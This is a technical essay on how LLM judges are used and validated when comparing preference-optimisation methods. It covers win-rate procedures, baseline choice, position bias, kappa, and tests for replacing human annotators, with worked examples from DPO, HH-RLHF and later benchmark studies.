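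The wording of the judge's prompt can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between DPO and PPO summaries. DPO won 47% of comparisons when they asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when they also asked GPT-4 to penalise unimportant details.

Helpfulness is the only criterion in the dialogue template, even when the prompt is a provocation. One test prompt is a request for the home address of J.B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune. The DPO model refused, and the chosen response gave some background on his family but no address. GPT-4 preferred the refusal because it emphasised privacy and the law, which is a reason to call it more responsible rather than more helpful. Qu and colleagues say they followed the DPO protocol. If they also used its wording, their 79% on harmless-base measures how often GPT-4 found their model's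 response to a provocation more *helpful* than the chosen one.

The judge can also be plainly wrong. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, the DPO model was asked for 7 plus 2, gave the right answer, and then described an "arithmetic-prefix method" that it had made up. GPT-4 preferred the dataset's chosen response, "11", and called it accurate. The paper prints an identical explanation under a question about the Second World War, so one of the two may be a copying error, but Rafailov and colleagues list the arithmetic verdict as a GPT-4 mistake.

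Sometimes a judge gives no usable verdict, for example when it refuses to compare two harmful responses. The researcher can query the judge again, drop the prompt, or count the comparison as a tie. Dropping the prompt is simplest, but the dropped prompts are probably not a random sample, since judges are most likely to refuse when the content is most harmful.

The version of the judge matters too. The two GPT-4 versions in the table came out three months apart, so the 2026 paper relies on a model more than three years old. Using an old judge makes results easier to compare with earlier ones, as long as the provider keeps it available. *RainbowPO* (2024), another paper on preference optimisation, took a different precaution by scoring its models with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-70B.

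### Order, ties and averages

Judges can favour a response because of its position in the template. Both HH-RLHF evaluations randomise the order of the responses so that neither side benefits on average. The main alternative is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, which requires a rule for handling conflicting verdicts.

Suppose a judge always picks the first response on 20% of prompts, whatever it says. On the other 80%, position has no effect, and the method beats the baseline four times out of five. The reported win rate then depends on the procedure:

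| Procedure | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Method always first | 84% |
| Method always second | 64% |
| Random order | 74% on average |
| Both orders, conflicts count as half a win | 74% |
| Both orders, conflicts count as losses | 64% |
| Both orders, conflicts dropped | 80% |

Randomizing the order and counting conflicts as half-wins give the same win rate on average, but randomizing adds noise because a method may happen to come first more often than its rivals. Dropping conflicts gives 80%, which is the win rate only among prompts where the judge picks the same response in both orders. This exaggerates the method's lead if the responses to the other prompts are close in quality.

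The dialogue template in the DPO paper has no option for a tie, so GPT-4 had to choose even between near-identical responses. Other templates allow ties, and the win rate then depends on how the researcher counts them. For example, 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses give a win rate of 60% if ties count as losses, 70% if each counts as half a win, and 75% if the researcher drops them.

The last step is to average the results over all prompts, weighting each prompt equally. A win counts the same whether the winning response was slightly clearer or the only one in readable English.

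Some papers use "win rate" for a different quantity. In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) reran DPO on HH-RLHF with 100 and then 500 test prompts to check their code. They describe their win rate as the share of prompts on which the model correctly distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. By that definition, it is a ranking accuracy and involves no judge or baseline response. They report findings in line with the DPO paper's, but the two papers' win rates are not comparable.

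### Why the baseline matters

HH-RLHF's chosen responses are a weak baseline, especially in the two subsets that Qu and colleagues used, which date from the earliest stage of Anthropic's data collection.

An invented example shows how a weak baseline affects a comparison. Two methods, A and B, answer ten provocative prompts. An ideal judge grades every response from 0 to 10 and always prefers the response with the higher grade.

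| Prompt | Chosen response | SFT model | Strong model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

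Both methods win 90% of the time against the chosen responses, so they look equally good, but B beats A on eight of the ten prompts when the judge compares them directly. The 90% win rate also makes A look better than its average grade of 5.3 does. A scores 70% and B 90% against the SFT model, and they score 0% and 10% against the strong model.

The Bradley-Terry curve explains this compression more generally, because it is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends. An improvement of 0.2 in reward raises a win rate of 50% to 55%, but 85% only to 87.4% and 95% only to 95.9%. Random variation in the win rate also shrinks towards the ends, but more slowly, so detecting the same improvement takes about twice as many prompts at 85% as at 50%, and about five times as many at 95%.

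A high win rate against a weak baseline is also weak evidence of absolute quality, because a program that answers every prompt with the same polite refusal could achieve one. If the harmless-base test set resembles the sample that Chehbouni and colleagues read, about 88% of the baseline responses are garbled or harmful. A judge of harmlessness should prefer the refusal in all of those cases and about half the time in the rest, for a win rate of about 94%, well above the 79% for LSC-DPO. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 may also have given weight to helpfulness.

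In the same paper, Qu and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B with their method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from a language model, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline responses. The win rates were 21% and 16%, compared with 82% to 87% on helpful-base. The stronger baseline is probably the largest factor in the drop, but not the only one, because the training data, the prompts and the judge also differed.

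Researchers have three main alternatives to the chosen response:

- **The SFT model's output.** *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes win rates against either GPT-4 or the SFT model. The SFT model shows directly how much preference optimisation added. It is also close in quality to the trained models, so win rates tend to stay in the range where differences are visible. But two papers with different SFT models can't compare their numbers.
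- **A strong model's output.** Everyone can use the same file of responses, and there is room to improve. If the baseline is too strong, however, the scores bunch together near zero. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) moved its AlpacaEval 2 results to an appendix because its models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were too close together.
- **The other methods' outputs.** Head-to-head comparison answers the question that a ranking raises, and it doesn't rely on preferences being transitive. The difficulty is the number of comparisons. Qu and colleagues list 12 models for each base model in their AlpacaEval 2 results. Comparing each with one baseline on 805 prompts takes 9,660 judgements, and comparing all 66 pairs takes 53,130.

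Comparing only the two or three leading methods head-to-head avoids most of that additional judging. In the ten-prompt example, ten extra judgements would have been enough to break the tie between A and B.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

Most papers on preference optimisation now report at least one of three general benchmarks, either alongside HH-RLHF or instead of it.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
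|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-turn questions in 8 categories | 805 instructions from 5 datasets | 500 mostly technical problems |
| Baseline | None | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| Judge's task | Grade one response from 1 to 10 | Choose between two responses | Choose between two responses, in both orders |
| Reported result | Average grade | Raw and length-controlled win rates | Win rate |

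MT-Bench has no baseline that could make it too easy or too hard, but its grades barely separate the methods. Of the four Llama3-8B models in the LSC-DPO paper, three scored 6.9 out of 10 and the one trained with plain DPO scored 6.6. On AlpacaEval 2, the same models' length-controlled win rates ranged from 19.2% to 22.7%.

AlpacaEval originally compared models with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and version 2 replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo. According to *RainbowPO*, the instructions represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. The judge gives a probability rather than a win or loss, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added the length-controlled win rate to correct for judges' preference for long responses. Papers such as *SP^2DPO* (2026) report both win rates.

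Arena-Hard lets the judge declare a tie or a decisive win, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and converts the result into a win rate against the baseline. Version 2.0 has different prompts and uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline. When Qu and colleagues scored one SFT model with the same judge on both versions, its win rate was 26.4% on the older version and 9.2% on 2.0.

The three benchmarks provide little evidence about harmlessness. MT-Bench covers areas such as writing, coding and mathematics, Arena-Hard consists largely of technical problems, and AlpacaEval 2 takes one of its five sets of prompts from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and none from the harmlessness half. A model that readily helps with harmful requests could rank first on all three. Researchers who want to evaluate harmlessness therefore still use HH-RLHF, despite its weak baselines.

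### How the rating scale changes the result

When a judge grades single responses, as in MT-Bench, researchers also have to choose a grading scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice affects agreement with people. Twelve graduate students and six language models graded the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range.

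The researchers averaged the grades within each group and compared the two averages using the intraclass correlation coefficient. The coefficient equals 1 when both sets of grades are identical, and it falls if the groups rank items differently or if one group is consistently harsher.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| ToxiGen (toxic statements) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
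| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Overall, human and model grades agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10, the scale closest to MT-Bench's own. On the MT-Bench items alone, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.570. But with only 25 items, a rough 95% interval around that figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so these results are not enough to establish which scale suits MT-Bench. The overall differences are also modest, with an average distance between human and model grades of 11.1% of the scale on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10.

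The choice of items had a much larger effect than the choice of scale. Human and model grades agreed well on toxicity and poorly on open-ended answers, which are closer to what a helpfulness judge has to assess. On the MT-Bench items, the models also agreed less with each other than the students did. The reliability of the average grade on the 0–5 scale was 0.63 for the models and 0.90 for the students. Part of that gap arises because there were twelve students and only six models, and averaging over more raters increases reliability, but by the standard formula six students would still have reached about 0.82.

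Li and colleagues also checked whether each model graded consistently across the three scales. Consistency averaged about 0.94 on STS-B, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where it was 0.48 for the smallest judge, Mistral-7B. Doubling a judge's grade out of 5 therefore does not reliably give the grade it would have awarded out of 10. Changing the judge's sampling temperature generally mattered less. For Llama-3.3-70B on the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 at all four temperatures tested.

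Pairwise judging, as in the two HH-RLHF evaluations, avoids the problem of scales because the judge just has to pick the better response. But a win rate is meaningful only relative to its baseline. It doesn't show when both responses are bad, whereas grades would if both scored 3 out of 10.

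## How judges are checked against human raters

Researchers can't use the labels in HH-RLHF to check a judge's verdicts on new responses, so they usually have people and the judge rate some of the same pairs. They find that the judge agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other, conclude that it can replace human raters, and use it on everything else.

This argument has four premises:

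- The pairs in the check resemble the pairs on which researchers later use the judge.
- The agreement comes from recognising quality, not from chance.
- A judge that agrees with people on single pairs also ranks methods as people would.
- The human raters can tell which response is better, so agreeing with them is worth something.

### The human study behind DPO

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human raters using summaries of Reddit posts. They recruited 25 volunteers, all students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, and gave each 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The other came from DPO, the SFT model or PPO at temperature 1, so that the study covered good, middling and poor summaries.

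Two volunteers rated each DPO pair and each PPO pair, and one rated each SFT pair. One volunteer didn't respond for the DPO comparison, which left 275 judgements instead of 300. The researchers then dropped ties, which made up about 1% of judgements.

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs sampled | 150 | 125 | 100 |
| Raters per pair | 2 | 1 | 2 |
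| Judgements without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Human-human agreement | 65% | – | 87% |
| GPT-4-human agreement, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4-human agreement, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |

The concise prompt also told GPT-4 to penalise unimportant details. With either prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and Rafailov and colleagues concluded that it was a reasonable proxy for human raters. The study is too small to show more than rough parity. Only about 125 DPO pairs had two human verdicts, so with sampling error the 65% agreement between people could be anywhere from about 57% to 73%.

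The study compared GPT-4 with human raters only on summarisation, but researchers also used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF dialogues. A volunteer can check a summary against the post on the screen, but can't check a legal deadline in a tenant's long letter the same way. Judging harmlessness also means deciding whether the assistant should have answered at all, which doesn't come up with a summary. GPT-4 may agree with people just as well on dialogues, but the study provides no evidence of this.

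### Ties, chance and Cohen's kappa

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, made the most influential argument for replacing human raters with LLM judges. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of first-turn comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other in 81%. The rates fell to 66% and 63% when ties were included and GPT-4's verdict was counted as a tie if it changed when the responses swapped places. On both measures, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but only the 85% figure suggests near-consensus.

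Part of the difference is that chance agreement is higher with fewer options. Two raters who pick at random agree half the time if they have two options and a third of the time if they have three. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

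The same agreement rate can produce very different kappas. Suppose a judge and a human each compare a method with a baseline on 100 prompts and agree on 80 of them:

| | Balanced verdicts | 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the method | 40 | 70 |
| Both prefer the baseline | 40 | 10 |
| Only the judge prefers the method | 10 | 10 |
| Only the human prefers the method | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
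| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.375 |

With balanced verdicts, each rater prefers the method half the time, so chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$ and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.60$. In the second case, each rater prefers the method 80% of the time, so chance agreement rises to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ and kappa falls to $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$. Here the judge picks the method on half of the 20 prompts where the human prefers the baseline. A program that always picked the method would also agree with this human 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

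Lopsided verdicts are common on HH-RLHF, where weak baselines raise win rates to around 80% or more. They also affect the DPO study, where people preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 in 83% of judgements. A rule that always picked the temperature-0 summary would therefore have agreed with them 83% of the time, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed 85% of the time. Its kappa with people works out at about 0.40, compared with 0.54 between people, although with only 100 pairs the difference could be due to chance. On the DPO pairs, kappa is about 0.33 between GPT-4 and people and 0.28 between people.

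Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge. If a judge correctly identifies 80% of a method's wins and 80% of its losses, its kappa is 0.60 when people prefer the method half the time, but 0.35 when they prefer it 90% of the time. A lower kappa on one dataset than on another therefore doesn't show that the judge is worse at the first task.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

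Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested how well current judges hold up on these measures. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models by nine providers. They used temperature 0 and a single pairwise template, and suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where possible. The items came from three benchmarks:

- **MT-Bench**, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts according to preference.
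- **JudgeBench**, with 350 items in mathematics, coding and other areas, labelled for objective correctness.
- **RewardBench**, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, designed for testing reward models.

The table shows seven of the judges. Exact match is the share of verdicts that match the human label, and repeatability measures agreement between repeated runs on the same items.

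| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Position bias | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 | 0.932 |
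| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.125 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 0.013 | 0.889 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its exact match, with an average gap of 38.6. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because their exact match excludes comparisons that the experts called ties, while their kappa appears to include them.

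Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exact match of 84.9% but a reported kappa of 0.511, a gap of about 34 points. If chance agreement is one-third, as the paper assumes for MT-Bench, an exact match of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement. Including ties therefore accounts for about half of the gap, and correcting for chance accounts for the rest. The 67% is close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included.

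Judges that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the paper's summary gives the largest shift as 14. Some of this movement is noise, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 points of each other, and neighbours differ by less than a point on average. Llama's drop is too large to be noise. Its kappa of 0.283 on JudgeBench means it was only modestly better than chance at identifying the correct answer.

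Across three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 to 0.487 and then to 0.606, but on MT-Bench it rose only from 0.451 to 0.457. The newer models got much better at recognising correct answers, while their agreement with human preferences barely changed. One likely reason is that the experts disagree among themselves, which limits how well any judge can match them.

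A judge can also be highly repeatable but biased. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992, and the worst position bias, 0.192, which means that about 69% of its verdicts went to the same position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdicts on every run, which explains what the paper calls a paradox.

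Judges were less stable on harder items, on average. Swapping the order of the responses changed about 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and about 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were instead more stable on JudgeBench, where they changed only about 2% of their verdicts.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar pattern with two small judges that graded 300 answers from a version of GPT-2. Llama-3-8B gave identical grades in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their grades had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average human grade. The nine human annotators' grades had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is unusually high for open-ended answers, so the result needs to be confirmed with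 other raters.

Norman and colleagues found reassuringly little verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer responses. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They caution that this holds for one template and one way of measuring the bias. The correlations are also oddly small, since chance alone would typically produce one of about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 comparisons. A good judge should also show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer.

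RewardBench's standard loader always puts the chosen response first, which prevents kappa from measuring how well a judge agrees with the labels. Because every label points to the first position, the judge's observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of verdicts it gives to that position. Kappa is therefore 0, even for a judge that is right 95% of the time. The researchers had expected this to make RewardBench useless, but once they randomised the order, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

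They recommend that anyone who plans to use a judge report kappa next to raw agreement, swap the order of the responses, repeat each run at least three times and test on two different kinds of benchmark. These steps would catch most of the problems above, but they don't include a human check on the responses the judge will compare. A judge could therefore pass every step and still rank training methods incorrectly.

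### Agreement on single pairs and the ranking of methods

An agreement rate measures how often a judge matches human raters on individual pairs, but papers on preference optimisation need a judge that ranks methods correctly. A judge can have high agreement and still rank methods wrongly, or have low agreement and rank them correctly, because the ranking depends on which methods its errors favour as well as how many errors it makes.

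Suppose people prefer method A to the baseline on 60 of 100 prompts and method B on 55. The first judge errs on 30% of prompts at random. It gives A 54 wins (42 of the 60 real ones, plus 12 of the 40 losses) and B 52, which shrinks the gap from five points to two but keeps the order right. The second judge errs on only 10% of prompts, but most of its errors favour B. It counts eight of A's wins as losses and two of A's losses as wins, while for B it counts two wins as losses and eight losses as wins. This gives A 54 wins and B 61, so the second judge gets the order wrong even though it agrees with people more often than the first.

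A judge's win rate for a method can differ from the human win rate by as much as the disagreement rate. At 85% agreement, each method's win rate could be off by up to 15 percentage points. Some of the judge's errors usually cancel out, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much.

In the DPO study, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with people 79% of the time on the SFT pairs, yet the win rate it produced, 32%, was 11 points below the human figure. If both win rates cover the same judgements, about 16 in every 100 were wins according to people but losses according to GPT-4, and 5 were the reverse. On the DPO pairs, agreement was lower, at 67%, but the errors were more balanced, so the win rate was off by 4 points.

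Results from the two prompts also show that choosing a judge by its agreement rate can be a mistake. On the DPO pairs, the simple prompt matched human judgments slightly more often than the concise one, but only the concise prompt favored DPO over PPO, as people did. This is weak evidence against the simple prompt, because its result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt because its win rates were closer to the human ones.

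With the concise prompt, GPT-4 ranked all four systems in the same order as people did: DPO, PPO at temperature 0, the SFT model and PPO at temperature 1. This is encouraging, but the test covered only four systems, and the other three systems' human win rates against PPO at temperature 0 ranged from 17% to 58%. Neighbouring methods in published rankings are often much closer. A convincing test would have both people and the judge compare several methods that are about as close in quality as the ones in dispute.

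Replacing many raters with one judge also changes how errors add up. One rater may prefer short summaries and another detailed ones, and these differences partly cancel in the average. A single judge applies the same preferences to every pair, so adding prompts reduces the random error in its win rate but not the bias.

### Specialists, crowdworkers and the human standard

The replacement argument is easy to satisfy when human raters often disagree. In the extreme case, if two people and a judge all choose by flipping coins, any two of them agree 50% of the time. The judge then matches human agreement, even though none of their choices depend on the quality of the responses. Since crowdworkers' labels are noisy, it matters whether a judge also agrees with subject experts.

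Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared an LLM judge with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 instructions for each field, on topics such as food allergies and depression, and had the experts and the judge choose between two responses to each. On overall preference, the judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Agreement varied across narrower questions, such as which response was more accurate or better tailored to the person.

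These rates are close to the 65% agreement between volunteers in the DPO study, so they don't by themselves show that judges are unusually bad in specialist fields. The relevant comparison is how often two psychologists agree with each other. The judge does about as well as a colleague would if that figure is 65%, but much worse if it is 90%. The four-point difference between dietetics and mental health is also too small to interpret with only 25 instructions per field.

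Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared judges with people over a much wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items, and they tested 11 models that are now outdated. Where possible, they gave the models the instructions that the human annotators had received. On datasets with categories, GPT-4o's kappa averaged only 0.28, but the average hides an enormous range:

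| Dataset | What the judge assesses | GPT-4o's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-natural | Following instructions | 0.84 |
| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 |
| LLMBar-adversarial | Following instructions, with misleading responses | 0.58 |
| Medical-safety | Safety in medical conversations | 0.01 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | –0.24 |

Agreement was lowest on toxicity and safety. Models often refused to give a verdict on these items, and the researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones. All six models in the main results had a negative kappa on DICES-990, which the random answers can't explain because they pull kappa towards zero. The negative values suggest that the models shared a standard for what counts as unsafe that differed from the raters', or possibly that the labels were coded inconsistently. Human raters didn't agree closely on those conversations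 either, with a kappa of 0.27 between one rater and the group's combined verdict.

In JUDGE-BENCH, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on datasets with graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. They also point out that people and models can agree because they share a bias. They leave pairwise preference evaluation to future work, so JUDGE-BENCH is only indirect evidence about win rates.

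### Tests for replacing annotators

Most researchers who report agreement set no threshold in advance, so almost any result can pass as good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the replacement argument into a statistical test with a clear pass mark. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

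1. Leave out one annotator, $j$.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with $j$.
3. Calculate $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as $j$, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which $j$ does at least as well as the judge. Equal scores count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person.
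5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three annotators pick A, A and B on one item, and the judge picks A. When the test leaves out the third annotator, the judge agrees with both of the others and the third annotator agrees with neither, so the item counts only for the judge. When it leaves out the first, the judge and the first annotator each agree with one of the other two, so the item counts for both the judge and the first annotator.

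Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on the tenth, a subset of MT-Bench in which three experts had judged 120 comparisons. Those experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49.

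That failure seems at odds with the 2023 MT-Bench result, since GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time and did at least as well as an expert on 77% of comparisons. It may have failed because there was too little data. Each comparison had only about two expert verdicts, so leaving out one expert left a single verdict to compare with. The test passes a judge only if the data show that it is adequate, and even a decent judge will struggle to pass when people often disagree. A fail therefore doesn't show that the judge is worse than an expert.

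With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a judge can be almost 20 points behind each expert and still pass the test if there are enough items. That margin may be acceptable for labelling a large dataset on a small budget, but it is generous for ranking methods that are a few points apart. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the annotators' majority verdict gets the best possible score on their measure, even when the majority is wrong.

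The original test requires a record of who made each judgement and works best when the same people rate every item, but large preference datasets often lack both. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to need only several verdicts per item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human verdicts each, replaces one verdict per item with the judge's, and measures how much disagreement among the verdicts changes. The judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than a set proportion, 10% by default, in at least 95% of the samples.

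In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Using the best of five prompting techniques for each judge raised the number to 95, but choosing the prompt after seeing the results makes passing by chance more likely. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so passing on one dataset is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another.

Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where chance-corrected human agreement is at least 0.2. HH-RLHF may narrowly meet this threshold, with a kappa of about 0.26 between workers and researchers. But each of its pairs has only one label, and both tests need at least three annotators. Justifying a judge on these prompts therefore requires new human verdicts, preferably on responses from the models being compared.

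### When more than one verdict is defensible

These tests treat disagreement between annotators mostly as noise around a shared verdict. For some pairs there may be no such verdict.

Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test on the whole pool of annotators and still disagree with a smaller group within it. They suggest running the test separately for each group if the labels record which group each annotator belongs to. This helps when the disagreement is between groups, but not when a single annotator finds both verdicts reasonable and has to pick one.

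Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items that have more than one reasonable verdict. They argue that forcing raters to pick one can lead to selecting the wrong judge model, because people and models may choose differently among the reasonable verdicts. They propose asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

An invented example shows how this can change the choice of judge. Out of 100 pairs, 60 have a clearly better response, which people always identify. People would accept either response in the other 40, but when forced to choose, they pick the longer one 36 times. Judge 1 picks the better response in 54 of the clear pairs and chooses at random on the other 40. Judge 2 picks the better response in only 48 of the clear pairs and always chooses the longer response on the other 40.

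| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 60 clear pairs | 54 | 48 |
| Agreement on the 40 open pairs, one verdict allowed | 20 | 36 |
| Total, one verdict allowed | 74% | 84% |
| Total, either verdict accepted on open pairs | 94% | 88% |

When raters must choose one response in every pair, Judge 2 scores ten points higher than Judge 1 because it shares a habit with the raters. When either verdict counts as correct on the open pairs, Judge 1 scores six points higher because it does better on the clear pairs. HH-RLHF records only forced choices, so its labels can't be used to separate the clear pairs from the open ones.

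## Systematic errors in model judgements

A judge that always picks the longer of two comparable responses makes the same kind of error on every prompt, which favours methods that produce longer responses. To demonstrate a bias like this, an experiment has to change one feature of a comparison while keeping response quality the same. This is easy for a response's position but much harder for its length, style or authorship.

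### Position

Swapping two responses changes only their order, so a different verdict must come from position bias or chance. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare the responses of 15 models with GPT-4 baselines. Their prompt asked for the better response without an explanation. After the swap, GPT-4o picked a different response in 58.3% of pairs on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard.

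They suggest that many of these responses were too similar to tell apart, or that GPT-4o was guessing. Guessing alone can't fully explain the 58.3% conflict rate on AlpacaEval. A judge with no position bias picks a given response with the same probability $a$ in either order, so two independent verdicts conflict with probability $2a(1-a)$, which is at most 50%. A judge that ignored quality would have to pick the same position about 70% of the time to produce a 58.3% conflict rate.

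The 2026 judges that Norman and colleagues tested were much more consistent on MT-Bench, although the responses in those pairs may have been easier to tell apart.

Judging every pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties removes the advantage a response gets from its position, but it discards information. At GPT-4o's conflict rate on AlpacaEval, only 42% of comparisons would have a winner.

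### Contradictory verdicts

Counting conflicts as ties also leads to contradictions when researchers compare more than two responses. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had several judges compare pairs of responses to the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts, and recorded conflicts as ties. In 24.3% of sets of five responses, GPT-4o's verdicts contained a contradiction, such as A beating B and B beating C without A beating C.

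Most contradictions involved ties. In a typical case, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences can each be too small to detect and still add up to a noticeable one.

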